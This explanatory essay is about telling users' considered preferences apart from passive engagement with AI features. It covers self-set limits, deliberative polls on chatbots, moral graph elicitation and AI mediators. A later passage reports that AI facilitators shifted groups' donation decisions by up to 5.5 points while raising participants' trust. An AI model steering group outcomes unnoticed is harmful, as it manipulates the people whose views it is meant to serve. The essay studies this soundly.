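| Guided reflection | Varied examples and reasons | Not tested after the session | 15 to 20 minutes | High | High |
| Delayed ratings | Some of what happened next | Easy to check by asking again | Under a minute per item | Moderate | Low |
| Self-set limits | Past use, and ideally a trial of the limit | Good for phone limits over 12 weeks | A few minutes, and the loss of an option | Lower, because the limit has consequences | Low, but the setup can steer people |

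A self-set limit is probably the best single method for finding out whether Ana merely goes along with drafts. If she decides in advance whether drafts will appear, and either answer takes one tap, declining them is as easy as accepting them. She also has to live with the result, so she has less reason to choose the answer that makes her sound like a good daughter.

The method works only if the screen has no option preselected and Ana can choose separately for different kinds of message. Suppose she keeps drafts for train times and turns them off for condolences. If she had been sending almost every drafted condolence, her log was misleading evidence of what she wanted for those messages. If she keeps drafts for everything and is still happy with that after three months, the developer has good evidence that she prefers them. If she says she doesn't mind either way, the developer shouldn't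 treat her use of drafts as enthusiasm.

A considered attitude requires having the facts and thinking about the trade-offs, and her choice alone doesn't show whether she has done either. Delayed ratings can supply some of the facts, so collecting a few before she chooses would help. A reflective interview would be excessive for train times, but it might be worth 15 minutes if she can't decide what she thinks about condolences.

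### Combining asking with observing

A developer can't ask Ana about every message because she would soon stop answering. But it can ask about a few and use her answers to interpret the rest of her behaviour. Milli and colleagues mention an earlier method of this kind, which uses passive engagement only to the extent that it agrees with, and helps predict, what users say they want. Another method they mention tracks whether users come back later, which may reflect a more deliberate judgment than lingering on a post.

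Some kinds of behaviour are closer to endorsement than others. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 715 American users of X said they held with the values expressed in posts. The accounts people followed, and the posts they liked or shared, tended to match their values. The posts they replied to matched much less closely, and those Democrats replied to went slightly against their stated values. One likely reason is that people reply to argue. Yet code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. The researchers had few replies to study and haven't shown that replies cause the mismatch, but a company that treats all engagement alike is probably making a mistake.

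For Ana's assistant, pressing a "draft" button is a bit like following an account, because she has to decide to do it. Sending a draft that was already in the box is more passive. Suppose the developer asks users about a small random sample of their messages a week later. They are glad to have sent 95% of the drafts they requested, but only 40% of the drafts they found waiting. The developer could then count each draft a user is glad of as +1 and each of the others as −1. For 60 requested drafts and 40 waiting ones, the estimated score is:

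(57 − 3) + (16 − 24) = 46

Now suppose a new version of the assistant fills the box more often, so that users send 80 waiting drafts instead of 40, and nothing else changes:

(57 − 3) + (32 − 48) = 38

Drafts sent rise by 40%, from 100 to 140, but the score falls. A developer would release the new version if she looked only at the log, but would keep the old one if she had also asked users. The calculation gives equal weight to a draft that someone is glad of and one that she regrets, which may be wrong for condolences.

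The developer would have to keep asking, because the meaning of a behaviour can change. If the company started rewarding requests for drafts, its designers might make the button larger or put it where people press it by accident, and users might then be glad of far fewer than 95% of the drafts they request. The developer should also follow up with some of the people who ignore its questions, since users who don't care about drafts are probably the least likely to answer.

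## Asking groups to deliberate

Suppose Ana thinks people should say when AI has written their messages. She can label her own, but if nobody else does, she will look lazier than people who use AI without saying so. She wants everyone to label their messages, but her assistant has no setting for that. Parents who let their own child use AI for schoolwork but would ban it for every student have the same problem. Each person can choose only for herself or her own child, so her choices can't show that she wants a rule for everyone.

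Edelman and colleagues add that people may share a goal without anyone stating it. When politicians focus on test scores, parents and voters choose between ways to raise them, and nobody mentions wanting schools to produce creative adults. Edelman and colleagues' complaint that rankings leave out reasons also applies to groups. If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the reverse, they look like they differ in taste, but each side has arguments that the other could answer, and they have to talk to each other to hear them.

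### How a deliberative poll works

James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford University, introduced deliberative polling in the 1990s. It estimates what a population would think about an issue if people could consider it under good conditions. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, describe the method, which works roughly like this:

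1. Organisers recruit a sample of the population, as close to random as they can manage, and survey its opinions.
2. Participants get briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal.
3. They discuss the proposals in small groups, ideally of 8 to 15 people, with a moderator who expresses no opinions.
4. The groups put questions to a panel of experts.
5. Participants answer the survey again.

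Nobody asks participants to agree. A citizens' assembly also starts from a random sample, but it usually meets for longer and writes joint recommendations.

In most of these polls, a control group answers both surveys without deliberating. Researchers subtract the control group's change from the participants' change, because reading the news or thinking about the first survey can also change people's opinions.

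Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, now runs many of its polls by video. Software takes the moderator's place by managing the queue of speakers, prompting quiet people and moving the group through the agenda.

### What people concluded about AI

In October 2023, the lab and Meta, the owner of Facebook, held a weekend poll on how chatbots should treat their users. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, report that 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed 38 proposals, with 1,108 others as controls. These were among the largest shifts:

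| View | Country | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots should not use past conversations without telling the user | US | 35.7% | 51.8% |
| Chatbots should be humanlike | Spain | 37.7% | 53.7% |
| A chatbot with an entertaining personality should not answer questions outside that role | US | 42.7% | 58.3% |
| Chatbots should say that they are chatbots in every answer | Spain | 21.6% | 6% |

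The weekend caused only part of this movement. On the first proposal, American participants' average support fell by 0.97 points on the rating scale. Subtracting the change among controls leaves a fall of about 0.6, so nearly two fifths of the original drop would probably have happened anyway. Across the four countries, Chang and colleagues made 144 comparisons of this kind, and 30 showed a statistically significant effect, compared with about seven expected by chance alone. Deliberation therefore changed some opinions, but most didn't clearly move. Chang and colleagues rightly point out that an opinion people keep after hearing the case against it is also a considered one.

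One question was close to Ana's. Majorities in all four countries opposed letting people use chatbots to help with their relationships without the other person's knowledge, and majorities favoured allowing it if the other person knew. The question was mainly about romance, but Ana's mother might feel the same way. Nobody could learn that from Ana's log of sent drafts, because it records only Ana's choices.

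After participants spent a weekend deliberating about AI, the share who said it has a positive impact rose by 4 to 9 percentage points in each country, and the share who had used a chatbot rose by 7 to 12 points. This gives the argument from adoption some support, since thinking about AI didn't turn participants against it.

Companies' summaries of such results need checking. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) says that participants' perspectives changed by up to 20.5% on some questions. In Chang and colleagues' results, 20.5 points is the largest gain on any quiz question, and that question was about what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate. Participants' views on the proposals shifted by about 16 points at most.

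In October 2024, nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. They preferred actively choosing what an agent remembers about them to having a default or being asked only once, according to *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the lab. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* concludes from the same poll that people in these countries broadly support "a vision for personalized AI", provided users have controls. Both readings are fair, but a designer who read only the first would be more likely to leave Ana's message box empty until she had chosen.

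The lab held two more American polls in late 2025. In one, described in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado considered the proposals in Colorado's AI law, which covers software that helps make decisions about matters such as jobs and housing. The other poll also included India and had six companies as partners, including Meta and Microsoft. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that the 503 participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but were more open to those if users had safeguards, such as approving an action before the agent completes it. The lab planned another forum with more companies for 2026.

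Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that people in a separate survey project wanted this kind of control and preferred agents that ask permission, even if that makes the agents slower. That preference is easy to state in a survey, and someone who has to approve forty requests a day may come to feel differently.

### Agreement on a word

Nearly all participants in the 2023 poll wanted chatbots to disclose that they are chatbots. After deliberating, at most 5% in any country thought this unnecessary. But no method of disclosure won a majority in any country. Among Americans, 19% wanted a notice with every answer, 37% from time to time, and 39% only when a user first registers. A company could truthfully say that the public wants transparency and then choose whichever method is easiest for it.

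An earlier project, Collective Constitutional AI, ran into this problem. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about a thousand Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) lists some of the resulting statements, including "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". Two people can vote for the second statement and still disagree about what the right thing is in every case where it matters.

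*What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, by Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, shows how common such disagreement may be. It analyses 1,500 people's answers about how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most popular request, made by 49%, and no other value was requested by even a quarter. Many people asked for facts without elaborating, but those who explained what they meant wanted different things. Some wanted all sides of a question so that they could decide for themselves, and others wanted expert consensus or claims from reliable sources. A few wanted unpopular views they thought political correctness was suppressing. A chatbot asked about vaccines could hardly satisfy all of them. In one conversation the researchers examined, a user dismissed correct answers about the safety of COVID vaccines as propaganda.

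People disagreed openly on other questions. Of those who commented on whether AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% didn't. Of those who mentioned guardrails, the limits on what an AI will say or do, 65% wanted them and 23% objected.

These people wrote about 40 words each, so some of the disagreement could come from haste. Someone who asks for "all sides" might drop the request after hearing what it would mean for a question about the shape of the earth. The researchers also had to interpret short answers, and two people coding the same answers agreed only moderately. Still, a vote on the word "truthful" would not have shown the disagreement, whereas a discussion could.

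### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord and colleagues designed a procedure called moral graph elicitation to get past such words. They define a value as a criterion that someone uses to make choices and cares about for its own sake. A person picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for a proper talk. Only the second criterion is a value, because it reflects something she cares about in the friendship.

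The procedure starts from a real request, such as a Christian girl asking a chatbot whether to have an abortion. Participants might begin with a slogan like "pro-choice" or a rule like following a religious leader. A chatbot asks each of them what they think matters in answering her and summarizes their views in a short "values card". One participant wanted the answer to help her choose without imposing any other agenda. Another wanted it to help her find people with more life experience who could give her perspective. An answer could do both, though the starting positions looked irreconcilable.

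Participants then see pairs of cards and judge which value is wiser for that situation. Each judgment adds a link to a network, the moral graph:

(situation, value A, value B), where B is the wiser

A chatbot could then follow the values that people judge wisest in each situation. For a message to a bereaved aunt, one card might describe the importance of her hearing from the family quickly, and another the importance of mentioning something about her husband that only the sender would remember. If most people judged the second wiser for condolences, an assistant might ask Ana for a memory before drafting the message. When the subject is train times, people might judge the first wiser.

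Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three divisive requests. About 89% felt well represented by the process, and the same share thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value wasn't judged wisest. On the abortion request, values from women who had sought advice about having an abortion tended to rank highest, though nobody had told participants whom to treat as an expert.

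That is an impressive result for such a topic, but the researchers didn't go on to train a model on the graph, so participants who felt represented had judged only a collection of values, not the answers a chatbot would produce from it. Many said they left with a clearer idea of what mattered to them. They may have discovered this for themselves, or the interviewer may have supplied the idea, as could also happen in the one-to-one reflective interviews described earlier. Agreement about which values are "wiser" may also hide disagreements, since a devout participant and a secular one could both consider a value wise and apply it in opposite ways.

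Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman then helped write *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which applies the idea to institutions as well as chatbots. In its main example, a person wants meaningful connection, a platform records this as engagement, the company reports it as daily users, and investors see quarterly revenue. Each step loses more of what the person wanted. If companies and regulators used the structured records of values that Edelman and colleagues propose, a regulator could ask whether a product had brought people closer together. This would help with Ana's problem, because the record could include a family's or a town's shared values alongside each person's own.

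### AI as mediator and as delegate

Other researchers have used AI to help groups find common ground. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, published in 2024, collects each participant's opinion, drafts group statements and predicts which ones participants will endorse. Participants then criticise the best draft, and the system revises it. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that the study sampled 5,734 people in the UK, and that participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), groups were less divided afterwards, though the system gave minority views more than their proportional weight after processing the criticisms.

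Most people may sign a statement that settles very little, as the votes for doing the right thing show. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews objections to the system and concludes that endorsement alone is a poor measure of deliberation. People must also be able to trace and contest how the system used what they said.

A newer proposal, *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), has AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users because human deliberation takes so much time. This might produce decent compromises, but it removes the users' own thinking, which is what makes deliberation useful as evidence of their considered attitudes. If Ana's agent spends an evening weighing arguments about labels on AI messages, Ana still hasn't thought about them, and she may accept its conclusion the way she accepts its drafts.

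### Whether deliberation yields endorsement

A considered attitude should be informed, stable and the person's own. Deliberative polls inform people fairly well. In the 2023 poll, German, Spanish and American participants improved on all five quiz questions about chatbots, and Brazilians improved on four.

There is much less evidence that people's views stay stable after deliberation. The 2023 results come from one survey before the weekend and one after it, so they don't show whether Spaniards still wanted humanlike chatbots months later. Surveying the same people again after six months would be inexpensive.

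The briefing materials could steer participants' answers. An advisory committee vetted the 2023 materials, and outside organisations checked those for the 2025 forum on agents. This guards against crude bias, but the organisers still choose the questions. The 2023 poll asked how chatbots should behave, which left little room to say that there should be fewer of them. Comparing participants with the control group can't reveal steering, because the controls never saw the briefing. Researchers could test for it by giving randomly chosen groups different briefings, each of which the committee considered balanced.

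The pattern of change offers a partial clue to whether a slanted briefing moved the group. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deliberation that moves everyone in parallel from deliberation that changes who agrees with whom. Suppose three people rate a proposal at 2, 5 and 8 out of 10. If they end at 4, 7 and 10, everyone has moved up by 2, which a slanted briefing could easily cause. If they end at 8, 7 and 6, the average rises by the same amount, but each person has responded differently to the discussion. A persuasive new fact could also move everyone together, so parallel movement is only a reason to examine the briefing more closely.

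Some of the change may have come from using chatbots rather than from discussion, and chatbot use may even have changed more minds than the experts did. Chang and colleagues say that a significant number of participants tried chatbots after being invited.

The people who took part in the 2023 poll may not represent those who didn't. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people. A third were interested in taking part, and fewer than one in ten of the original group did. Chang and colleagues weighted the results to match each country's mix of ages, genders and education levels, and call the participants highly representative. But about 60% of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot in October 2023, whereas Pew found that 33% of American adults had used one in 2024. Weighting by age and education doesn't correct for an interest in AI. Comparing participants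 with controls doesn't reveal the problem, because the controls had also said they were interested.

Users and non-users gave broadly similar answers and their views shifted in the same directions, though non-users were somewhat more cautious. This slightly eases the concern about who took part. But the people most likely to be missing are those who go along with AI without thinking about it, since they are unlikely to give up a weekend to discuss chatbots.

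Even a perfectly representative sample would show only what everyone else might think after deliberating. Other people in Spain haven't heard the arguments, and a poll of 414 Spaniards doesn't authorise anything on their behalf. Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed in 2004 that a whole country deliberate shortly before an election. Automated moderators would make this cheaper, but they would have to avoid influencing the outcome.

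**Influence from AI moderators.** Gelauff and colleagues describe a Finnish experiment that randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by video with a human moderator, or on Stanford's platform without one. Opinions shifted similarly in all three groups, so software that mainly manages the speaking queue seems fairly harmless. But when the platform prompts a quiet person to speak, it can also suggest arguments that the group has hardly discussed.

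An AI that joins a group's discussion can change what the group decides. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three decided how to split real donations among charities after five-minute text chats. In the larger of the two experiments, some chats had an AI facilitator and others had none. The facilitators didn't make groups agree more, but they shifted the share going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants preferred having a facilitator, mostly because they felt it included everyone, although it didn't make participation more equal. They also reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which the facilitator influenced the outcome.

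Splitting a budget after a five-minute chat about charities is different from voting after a weekend with experts. But several majorities in the 2023 poll were below 53%, so a small influence from the AI could have reversed them. Participants' satisfaction wouldn't show whether this had happened, just as users' ratings don't reveal flattery. Organisers could check by running some groups without the AI and comparing the results.

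AI moderation may also affect who takes part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation with an AI facilitator, especially if they were sceptical of AI. An AI-moderated poll about AI could therefore lose critics, whose views are the most important to include.

### Deliberated views and later use

No published study appears to have compared what people concluded about AI after deliberating with how they later used it. Chatbot use rose during the 2023 poll, but the results don't show whether the people who became more favourable were the ones who tried a chatbot. Nor do they show whether Americans who decided that chatbots shouldn't use past conversations without telling users later changed their own settings.

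Researchers could find out by inviting users of an assistant like Ana's to deliberate about whether drafts should appear unasked. Afterwards, participants and a control group would choose from the same settings, with nothing preselected, and the researchers would track their settings for six months. If participants who had argued for an empty box chose one and kept it, their conclusion would be much better evidence of what they want. If most of them soon switched the drafts back on, the researchers would need to ask why, since they might have changed their minds or been tired.

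That experiment would cover only what people choose for themselves. Testing a view about a shared rule, such as labels on AI messages, would require a whole group to live under the rule for a while and then vote on whether to keep it. A family or a school could do that in a term.
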